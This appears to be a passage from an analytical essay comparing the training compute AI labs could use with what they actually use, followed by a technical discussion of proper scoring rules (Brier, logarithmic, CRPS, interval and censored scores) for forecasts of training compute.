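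That is about 18 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but the ratio exaggerates the labs' caution. It compares a data centre of late 2026 with a model of 2025, and 8-bit arithmetic with a training run that may have used 16-bit.

A fairer comparison uses the largest site of early 2025. Epoch AI's table of data centres shows xAI's Colossus 1 reaching 200,000 H100-equivalents on 17 February 2025. At 16-bit precision, 90 days on that site comes to

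200,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 6e26 FLOP,

or 1.2 times Grok 4.

| Site and precision | 90-day run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026, 8-bit | 9e27 | 18 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026, 16-bit | 4.7e27 | 9 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025, 16-bit | 6e26 | 1.2 |

Of the factor of 18, precision accounts for 2 and the growth of the largest site for 7.5. Only the remaining 1.2 comes from xAI using less compute than it had.

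Grok-3's training run used more compute than the calculated maximum because that maximum assumed an arbitrary limit of 90 days. Colossus 1 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 until the following February, enough for 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days. Grok-3 took 4.6e26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 133 days, which fits between the opening of the site and the release of the model.

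Both ends of the comparison are uncertain. The same table of data centres projected only 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 from July 2026, which would lower the multiple from 18 to about 14. The site had only 560,000 in April, so it may not have spent 90 days at full size by November, in which case a run that had to finish by then would have been smaller. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Nobody has shown publicly that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can reach 40% utilisation on a single job.

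The Grok 4 estimate is the weak point in the matched comparison. If it is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true multiple could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7. The run's date and precision are also assumptions.

The gap between the compute labs could use and the compute they do use has probably widened since early 2025, but by less than the headline multiple of 18 for November 2026 implies. If training Claude Mythos took 1.3e27 FLOP, that multiple falls to 7.

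### Other labs had more room

xAI is an unusual case because it has fewer chips than its main rivals and has put an unusually large share of them into single runs. The table below shows how much compute each developer had at the end of 2025, and what share of it a 90-day run of 1e27 FLOP would need at 8-bit precision. The estimates come from Epoch AI and from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

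| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share needed for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 12% to 14% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | 16% |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 25% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The figure's 90% interval still runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it uses an estimate of 1.4 GW from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta assume that each lab gets about half of its parent company's chips.

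Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed around half of them for three months. He thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible". By the end of the year, the same run would have taken 9% of OpenAI's compute at 8-bit precision, or 18% at 16-bit, but he still did not expect anyone to do it before 2027.

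These chips are spread over many sites, so a training run that used most of a developer's fleet would have to be distributed across them. In most cases, though, a run of 1e27 FLOP could fit at a single site. By December 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, nearly three times what such a run needs at 8-bit precision.

### Better returns elsewhere in training

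Each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. According to Epoch AI, this was because post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, had become a much better use of compute.

Before late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training was only about 1% of total compute, tripling it would add about 2% to that total, while tripling pretraining would add nearly 200%.

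In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training would give similar performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

This explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and spare compute. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which take more time and compute on a large model. It also needs good practice tasks, which take time to design.

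Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which the company would have seen as a disaster. A smaller flagship also suited the machines OpenAI had for serving it, as Vladimir_Nesov has argued.

Labs could save compute this way only temporarily. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it at that point would double total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this growth to end within little more than a year and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

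OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Experiments take most of the research budget

Most research compute never goes into a final training run. Labs use it to test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models they don't release. Epoch AI compared what three companies spent on the final runs of released models with what they spent on all research and development compute. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before their stock-market listings.

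| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If OpenAI had skipped its experiments and used every research chip for a single 90-day run in 2024, that run would have been roughly 2.6 times as large as all its final runs that year combined. This assumes OpenAI spent evenly through the year, in which case 90 days of research compute cost about $1.2 billion. The final runs cost about $480 million together. The run would not have been ten times as large, because 90 days covers only about a quarter of the year's spending.

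Skipping experiments to do a larger run would also have been risky, because the lab could have ended up with a worse model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, said that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run.

The percentages are rough. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last months of 2024. The documents listed $1 billion for research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, total research spending was $7 billion and the share for final runs was about 7%.

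MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research for those models.

All three shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Failed jobs and waiting waste more chip time in experiments than in final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, though how much larger is unknown.

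Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't.

### What customers are worth

Serving users accounted for less than a third of compute spending at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the periods for which figures are given here. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the split from the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute. At most 27% of that served paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. OpenAI's proportions in 2024 were similar, with $1.8 billion of its $6.8 billion going to serving. The OpenAI figures exclude the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in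 its own products.

Still, a large training run costs a lab more when customers would pay to use the same compute. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue with $2.4 billion of compute for serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of that compute.

A run of 1e27 FLOP at 8-bit precision takes about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 an hour. If those chips could have earned the average return from customers instead, the lost revenue would be nearly $5 billion. That overstates the true cost, because the next customer is probably worth less than the average one and some serving costs aren't compute. Still, the potential loss is large enough that a lab with a waiting list might keep its training runs modest.

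xAI faced this trade-off with a whole data centre. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 by then had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 1.9e27 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision. The company behind the largest known training run decided that the site was worth more as rented capacity.

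### Deliberate delay

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay over security concerns in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the filing described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft.

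That article is sceptical, noting that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It still concludes that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but we have only Anthropic's word for how long the delay is.

The chips stay in use during the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

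The delay also explains very little of the gap. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of only 1.2 in six weeks. The delayed run may not be smaller at all, because a lab whose fleet grows fourfold a year has about 17% more compute after six weeks.

Delaying a release doesn't make the training run any smaller, because the lab has already used the compute by then. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Decisions like these keep the largest training runs out of public view for longer.

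### Have returns fallen, or did labs pause?

Labs may use less compute than they could because larger pretraining runs stopped being worth the money. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute.

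Capabilities kept improving anyway. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year.

The other reading is that labs paused scaling up pretraining because reasoning offered higher returns and they had too few chips to do both. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was waiting for the returns to reasoning to fall to a similar level. On this view, Grok 4 is weak evidence about scale. Some observers told the publication Transformer that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, so it may have been a large run that used older methods.

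Labs may be keeping pretraining runs small because the returns to larger runs have fallen, or they may have only paused scaling. The evidence up to 2025 fits both explanations, because both predict small runs while compute is scarce and post-training takes little compute. Once those conditions end, labs should still keep runs small if returns have fallen, even with plenty of chips, whereas runs should grow again in 2026 and 2027 if labs only paused.

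The models of 2026 suggest that the slowdown in scaling pretraining compute was a pause. Many observers believe Claude Mythos is considerably larger than its predecessors and was pretrained with more compute. Mythos Preview scores about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, based on readings from a published chart. That gap is roughly seven months of progress at the recent rate. SpaceXAI also seems to be moving to larger models, with a Grok 5 of 6 trillion parameters.

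This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale no longer helps. It doesn't show how much scale contributed, however, because post-training improved at the same time and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the compute was divided. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 also hasn't been properly tested. The model is out, but there is no public figure for its training compute to compare with GPT-4.5's.

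If labs have resumed scaling, the next increase in training compute could be abrupt. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while their training runs had stopped growing, so they had more spare capacity relative to the size of each run than before. At the end of that year, OpenAI could have trained a model with twice Grok 4's compute on less than a tenth of its chips.

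## How do scoring rules work on a forecast of training compute?

A practice forecast is easier to score than a feasibility forecast because it eventually has an outcome. Suppose two people forecast the compute of the largest training run anyone will carry out by the end of a given year, and that run turns out to use 10^27.1 FLOP, or about 1.3e27. Each person gave a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP.

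| | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle estimate (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 27.5 | 0.5 | 3.2e27 | 7.2e26 to 1.4e28 |
| Forecaster B | 27.0 | 0.3 | 1e27 | 4.1e26 to 2.4e27 |

Forecaster B was closer and more confident, so any sensible rule should give B the better score. How much better depends on the rule, and if the outcome had been slightly different, the winner would also depend on the rule.

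### Why honesty should pay

Weather forecasters ran into the problem of bad scoring rules long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that a forecaster who knows the grading system may end up "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they think will happen. His remedy was to score probabilities by their squared error. If p is the stated probability of "yes", and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

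Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower is better. Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the number and changes nothing else.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Their expected score is

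q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report is optimal.

If the score were the distance between p and y without squaring, forecasters could improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believed the probability was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and lower scores are better.

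To use the Brier score on training compute, someone has to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question, and the choice of question can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose forecaster A's distribution gives an 84% chance that the largest run reaches 1e27 FLOP, and B's gives 50%. The run does reach 1e27, so A scores better, with 0.03 to B's 0.25. If the question is about 2e27 instead, A's probability is 65% and B's is 16%. The same run falls short of 2e27, so B scores better, with 0.02 to A's 0.43.

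### The logarithmic score

Scoring the whole distribution avoids the choice of threshold. The oldest way to do so comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Rational Decisions* (1952) suggested a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. If f(y) is the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome,

logarithmic score = −log₂ f(y).

Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better. With it, lower is better, as for the other rules here.

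Forecaster A's curve has a height of 0.58 at 27.1, which gives a score of 0.79 bits. B's has a height of 1.26, which gives −0.33 bits. A score can be negative because a narrow curve can be taller than 1. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Du (2020) explains in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a lead of one bit means a forecaster gave the outcome twice as much probability. B leads by 1.12 bits, so B gave values close to the outcome about 2.2 times as much probability as A did.

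The logarithm is needed to make the rule proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows what happens without it, using 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was 1.55 times the spread between the runs, so the forecasts were overconfident. Under the logarithmic score, forecasts would have scored best with 2.41 times that spread. When the score was the height of the curve, the best multiple was 0.05, so overconfident forecasters would have scored best by making their forecasts about twenty times narrower.

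The logarithmic score depends only on how much probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for giving it too little can be very large. If the largest run had been 1e28 FLOP, A would have beaten B by 6.6 bits, because A gave that outcome 94 times as much probability as B did. A forecaster who gives the outcome no probability gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset.

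### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is more forgiving. Let P(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less. Then

CRPS = ∫ (P(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracket equals 1 if x is at or above the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. At any single x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or less?" The CRPS adds these up over every possible threshold, so nobody has to pick one.

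Gneiting and Raftery also give a form that is easier to put into words:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two random draws from the forecast).

The first term penalises probability placed far from the outcome. The second gives back part of the penalty to forecasters who admitted they were uncertain. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with z = (y − μ)/σ, it comes to

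CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left.

- Forecaster A: z = −0.8, and the two terms give 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24.
- Forecaster B: z = 0.33, and the two terms give 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08.

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A's forecast scored the same as a single guess that missed by 0.24 of an order of magnitude, a factor of 1.7. B's scored the same as a guess that missed by a factor of 1.2.

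If the run had been 1e28 FLOP, the CRPS would have been 0.30 for A and 0.83 for B. A would still have scored clearly better, but by far less than a factor of 94. The CRPS is more lenient toward bad misses, and according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), whether a bad miss deserves an extreme penalty depends on the application. A surprise tenfold jump would be especially harmful for someone planning around the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to keep using the logarithmic score.

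Du has a more basic objection, that the CRPS is always best when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, even if the forecaster thought the median nearly impossible. This could easily happen with training compute. Suppose a forecaster thinks labs are equally likely to stay near 5e26 FLOP or jump to about 5e27, and draws two narrow humps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. If the outcome is at the centre of the upper hump, the CRPS is 0.26. If it is halfway between the humps, at 1.6e27, the CRPS improves to 0.22 even though the forecaster thought that value very unlikely, while the logarithmic score gets worse by 17 bits.

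### The interval score

Many compute forecasters give only a range. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty proportional to the size of any miss, so lower is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of miss adds as much to the score as ten units of width. Both forecasters' ranges contain the outcome, 27.1, so each score is just the width of the range, which is 1.28 for A and 0.77 for B. If the outcome had been 1e28, A would still have scored 1.28, but B would have missed by 0.62 and scored 6.9.

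Counting how often outcomes fall inside the ranges is a common check, but it can't replace the interval score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by three methods whose 95% ranges all contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average came second on that score, because its ranges shrank when the outcome was hardest to predict.

### Why compute needs a logarithmic scale

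All the scores above measure distance in orders of magnitude. Stating a distribution over FLOP directly would be a poor choice for a quantity that grows exponentially.

Suppose the largest training run starts at 5e26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year for two years, to 1.25e28. One forecaster expected fourfold annual growth and predicted 8e27. Another expected 6.25-fold growth, which is wrong by the same ratio, and predicted about 1.95e28. In FLOP, the first forecast is off by 4.5e27 and the second by 7e27, so the second error is over 50% larger even though the two forecasters were equally wrong about growth. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both forecasts are off by 0.19.

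*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for epidemics, which also grow exponentially. It shows that an error on the logarithmic scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. The logarithmic scale also stops the largest outcomes from dominating an average score. On the raw scale, the most recent year would determine almost all of that average, because a twofold overestimate of a 1e28 FLOP run is 250 times larger in FLOP than a twofold overestimate of a 4e25 FLOP run.

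The table shows what the change of scale does to the two forecasters, for the actual outcome and for one slightly higher.

| Rule | Outcome 10^27.1: A, B | Outcome 10^27.3: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, orders of magnitude | 0.24, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.18 |
| CRPS, FLOP | 1.5e27, 2.1e26 | 1.2e27, 5.8e26 |
| Logarithmic score, either scale | B leads by 1.12 bits | B leads by 0.13 bits |

If the outcome is 10^27.3 FLOP, or about 2e27, Forecaster A has the better CRPS on the logarithmic scale and B has the better one on the raw scale, because the long upper tail of A's wide distribution becomes much longer when converted into FLOP. The ranking under the interval score can also depend on the scale. If the outcome is 10^27.45 FLOP, A scores better in orders of magnitude and B scores better in FLOP.

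Changing the scale can't change which of two forecasts gets the better logarithmic score. It multiplies the probability density each forecast gives the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Brier scores don't change, because "more than 1e27 FLOP" describes the same event on any scale.

Even when compute is measured in orders of magnitude, as in the last column, the CRPS favours A and the logarithmic score favours B, so scale doesn't explain this disagreement. Du points out that strictly proper rules are certain to agree, on average, only that a perfect forecast scores best, and may rank two imperfect ones differently. The organisers of a forecasting contest should therefore name the rule and the scale before anyone knows the outcome. For training compute, the logarithmic score and the CRPS on log10 FLOP make a sensible pair, since the logarithmic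 score is sensitive to surprises and the CRPS is robust to them.

Bosse and colleagues also warn against computing the CRPS in raw units and then taking the logarithm of the result, instead of taking logarithms first. The resulting score is no longer proper, and in their simulated example overconfident forecasts scored best.

### Comparing with a baseline

A score on its own says little about ability, because some questions are easier than others. Someone who gives a 5% chance to events that happen 5% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.0475, while a forecaster who is equally well informed about coin flips will average 0.25. The usual solution is to compare each forecaster with a simple baseline on the same questions. For rules where a perfect forecast scores zero,

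skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. In Brier's original example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting the long-run rain frequency of 20% every time would have scored 0.44, so the forecaster's skill was 0.57.

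For training compute, the natural baseline is a continuation of the trend. Suppose the record at the start of the year was 5e26 FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4. Fivefold growth would take it to 2.5e27, or 27.4 on the logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of 0.4, this baseline has a CRPS of 0.18. Forecaster B's skill is then 0.54 and A's is −0.33, which means A's forecast scored worse than extrapolating the trend.

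A's skill would be higher against a different baseline. The simplest alternative is to predict that the largest known run won't change, and it hardly did between early 2025 and September 2026. A single guess of 5e26 misses by 0.40, which gives A a skill of 0.41 and B a skill of 0.79. A published skill figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster fixed the baseline in advance.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores, which divide by the baseline's score, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The division gives extra weight to outcomes on which the baseline does well, so a forecaster can gain by shifting their forecast towards the baseline. For the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but there are few forecasts of yearly compute records. Subtracting the two scores avoids the problem, since the forecaster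 can't affect the baseline's score. Subtraction is also the only option for the logarithmic score, which has no meaningful zero. By this difference in logarithmic scores, B did 0.74 bits better than the trend and A did 0.38 bits worse.

### What a few yearly outcomes can tell us

Forecaster B got the better score, but that doesn't make B the better forecaster. Even if the outcome were a random draw from A's distribution, B would get the better CRPS whenever the run used less than about 1.9e27 FLOP, which would happen 32% of the time.

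Scoring more outcomes helps identify the better forecaster, but only slowly. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time over 50 questions.

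Those questions were independent, and yearly compute records aren't. The record can't fall, so each year starts from the last one's result. A single change, such as the labs' turn towards post-training in late 2024, can push several years' outcomes in the same direction. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores is about as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five years and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Half a decade of forecasts would tell us little more than one forecast does.

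Correlated questions also reward gambling if people only look at who came first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster who picks a winner for an election and answers every other question as if that result were certain. A compute forecaster could do the same with whether labs resume scaling up pretraining. Suppose ten questions all depend on this and the chance is 50%. An honest forecaster scores 0.25 on each. A gambler scores either 0 or 1 on all of them, so their expected score is worse, at 0.5, but they finish ahead of the honest forecaster half the time. This can happen under a proper scoring rule because the rule makes honesty the best way to get a good expected score, but not necessarily the best way to finish first.

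Scoring is also difficult because even the best estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of three. If the run estimated at 1.3e27 FLOP actually took 3.8e27, the correct CRPS would be 0.12 for A and 0.41 for B, and the ranking would reverse.

### Scoring feasibility by what labs do

A simple and appealing shortcut is to score feasibility forecasts in the same way, using the compute of the largest actual training run as the outcome. People already try to estimate that number, and forecasts that assumed, say, a level of spending that never happened need no special treatment.

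The main attraction of scoring against the record is that it's hard to evade. Someone who says that a run of 2e29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030 can always explain a much smaller record by saying that nobody chose to do it, unless they knew beforehand that the record would decide the score. And if labs are racing, the record may be close to the limit of what's feasible, as it seems to have been at xAI in early 2025.

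A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs about the quantity used to score the forecast. If that quantity is the compute of the largest actual training run, the best report is the forecaster's distribution for that run, even if the question is about something else.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the largest feasible training run is about 10^28 FLOP and that the largest run labs will actually do is about 10^27.1 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The table shows the score the forecaster should expect from each report if it is scored against the largest actual run.

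| Report | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the feasible maximum | 0.74 | 6.5 bits worse |
| Belief about the largest actual run | 0.17 | Best possible |

The forecaster who answers the feasibility question scores much worse than the one who predicts what developers will actually do. A third forecaster, who wrongly thinks that 10^27.1 is the most anyone could do, would score as well as the second. People who learn how the scoring works will report what they expect developers to do and label it feasibility, and planners will no longer be able to learn from the forecasts what a determined company or government could train.

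The scores would also depend on the labs' decisions. A forecaster who predicted the 90-day capacity of the largest site exactly would have missed Grok 4's training compute by 0.08 orders of magnitude in early 2025. By November 2026 the gap had widened to a factor of between 7 and 18, so an equally exact forecast would have missed by 0.8 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The forecaster would seem to have become much worse, even though the main change was in how labs used their chips.

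Meteorologists have studied a milder form of this problem. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) deals with forecasts of quantities that instruments measure imperfectly. When these forecasts are scored against the measurements, proper rules favour good forecasts of the measurement over good forecasts of the truth. They can also hide real changes in performance if measurement quality varies. Ferro corrects the scores so that, on average, they equal the scores the forecaster would have received against the true values.

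That kind of correction requires knowing how the errors behave, which a weather service can learn by testing its instruments. The gap between the feasible maximum and the largest actual run comes from labs' decisions about customers, experiments and safety, and nobody can measure in advance how those decisions will affect it. To correct for the gap, a scorer would first need a forecast of how much of their capacity labs will use.

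## How can a forecast be scored when the true limit is never seen?

Scorers don't have to predict labs' choices if they treat the largest actual run as evidence about the feasible maximum instead of a substitute for it. That run proves that the maximum was at least as large as the run itself, but the absence of a larger run doesn't show whether one was feasible.

Low forecasts are much easier to refute than high ones. If someone says that no developer could exceed 1e27 FLOP by some date, a single larger run by then proves them wrong. But a record far below 1e30 FLOP doesn't disprove a claim that 1e30 FLOP would be feasible.

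### A score from survival analysis

The largest actual training run shows only that the feasible maximum is at least that large. Medical statisticians call this kind of partly known outcome censored. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, the researchers know only that the patient's survival time is more than five years.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the usual logarithmic score for such data. For a patient who died during the study, it uses the height of the forecast's curve at the time of death. For a patient who outlived the study, it uses the probability that the forecast gave to surviving longer. Let P(x) be the forecast probability that the feasible maximum is x or less, and let A be the largest actual run. Then

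censored logarithmic score = −log₂(1 − P(A)).

Lower scores are better. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive this score in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* from a general principle, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the data and then compare the two. All the probability above the record goes into a single category, "more than A", because the data can't distinguish between values in that range.

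### Why the highest forecast always wins

Suppose three people forecast the largest 90-day training run that one developer could have started in November 2026. Each gives a normal distribution over the base-10 logarithm of the run's FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest actual run uses 10^27.1 FLOP.

| Centre of forecast | Probability above 10^27.1 | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 96.4% | 0.053 |
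| 10^29 | 99.993% | 0.0001 |
| 10^30 | 99.9999997% | Almost 0 |

The highest forecast gets the best score, whatever the labs choose to do. The score depends only on the probability that a forecast puts above A. Raising a forecast shifts probability to higher values, so it can't lower the probability above A. The higher forecast therefore scores at least as well for every possible A. A forecaster who wants a good score should say 10^30, or 10^40, regardless of what they believe. More years of data won't fix this, because the highest forecast wins every year.

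Other scoring rules have the same problem. Jonkers and colleagues give a version of the CRPS for censored outcomes in which a forecaster loses points only for probability placed below the record. The censored Brier score works the same way at each threshold.

Waiting for a surprisingly large run and scoring everyone then can reward exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested this approach on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible predictions, and another added 2.5 to each of them. Over all outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the good forecaster. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating as long as the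 extreme event doesn't happen, because nobody checks the forecast.

### What censored scores need

The censored score works in medicine because some patients die during the study. Their deaths count against forecasts of very long survival.

One such outcome would be enough to change the ranking of the three compute forecasts. If a lab pushed to the limit one year and the maximum turned out to be 10^28.2 FLOP, the ordinary logarithmic score would be 0.44 bits for the forecast centred on 10^28 and 9.67 bits for the one centred on 10^30. In a censored year like the one above, the 10^30 forecast gains only 0.053 bits, so it would need about 175 such years to make up the difference.

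xAI's largest training run in early 2025 may be the closest thing on record to an uncensored outcome, because it used most of the compute that the biggest known site could supply in 90 days. But other labs had more chips in total, spread over several sites, so even that run may have been well below the feasible maximum.

Censored scores also require the censoring to be unrelated to the quantity being forecast, given what is known about each case. This is easy to arrange by fixing the cut-off in advance. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives the example of a flood forecast that looks 168 hours ahead. The cut-off is at 168 hours whatever the river does, so a suitable score stays proper. Even then, the score can't test what a forecast implies about later times. Jonkers and colleagues point out that researchers who follow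 patients for two years can't check an estimate of five-year risk.

Labs choose how much compute to use for training rather than fixing a cut-off in advance, and the same conditions affect both that choice and the feasible maximum. Paying customers help to finance new data centres, which raises the maximum, but they also give a lab a reason to keep its chips out of training. If the largest observed run is small, the maximum could therefore be either small or unusually large. The two quantities are also linked because no run can exceed the maximum.

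*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) studies the medical version of this problem. In its example, patients with advanced tumours both relapse sooner and drop out of the study sooner, so those who drop out differ from those who remain. In simulations where about half the outcomes were censored, the error in a standard Brier score grew as the link between the event and the censoring became stronger. With the strength of that link held fixed, the error grew especially fast once more than about 80% of outcomes were censored. For forecasts of the feasible maximum, close to 100% of outcomes are censored. The paper's corrected score reduced the error by 12% to 16% on average across 12 datasets, but it requires an assumption about how the event and the censoring are related.

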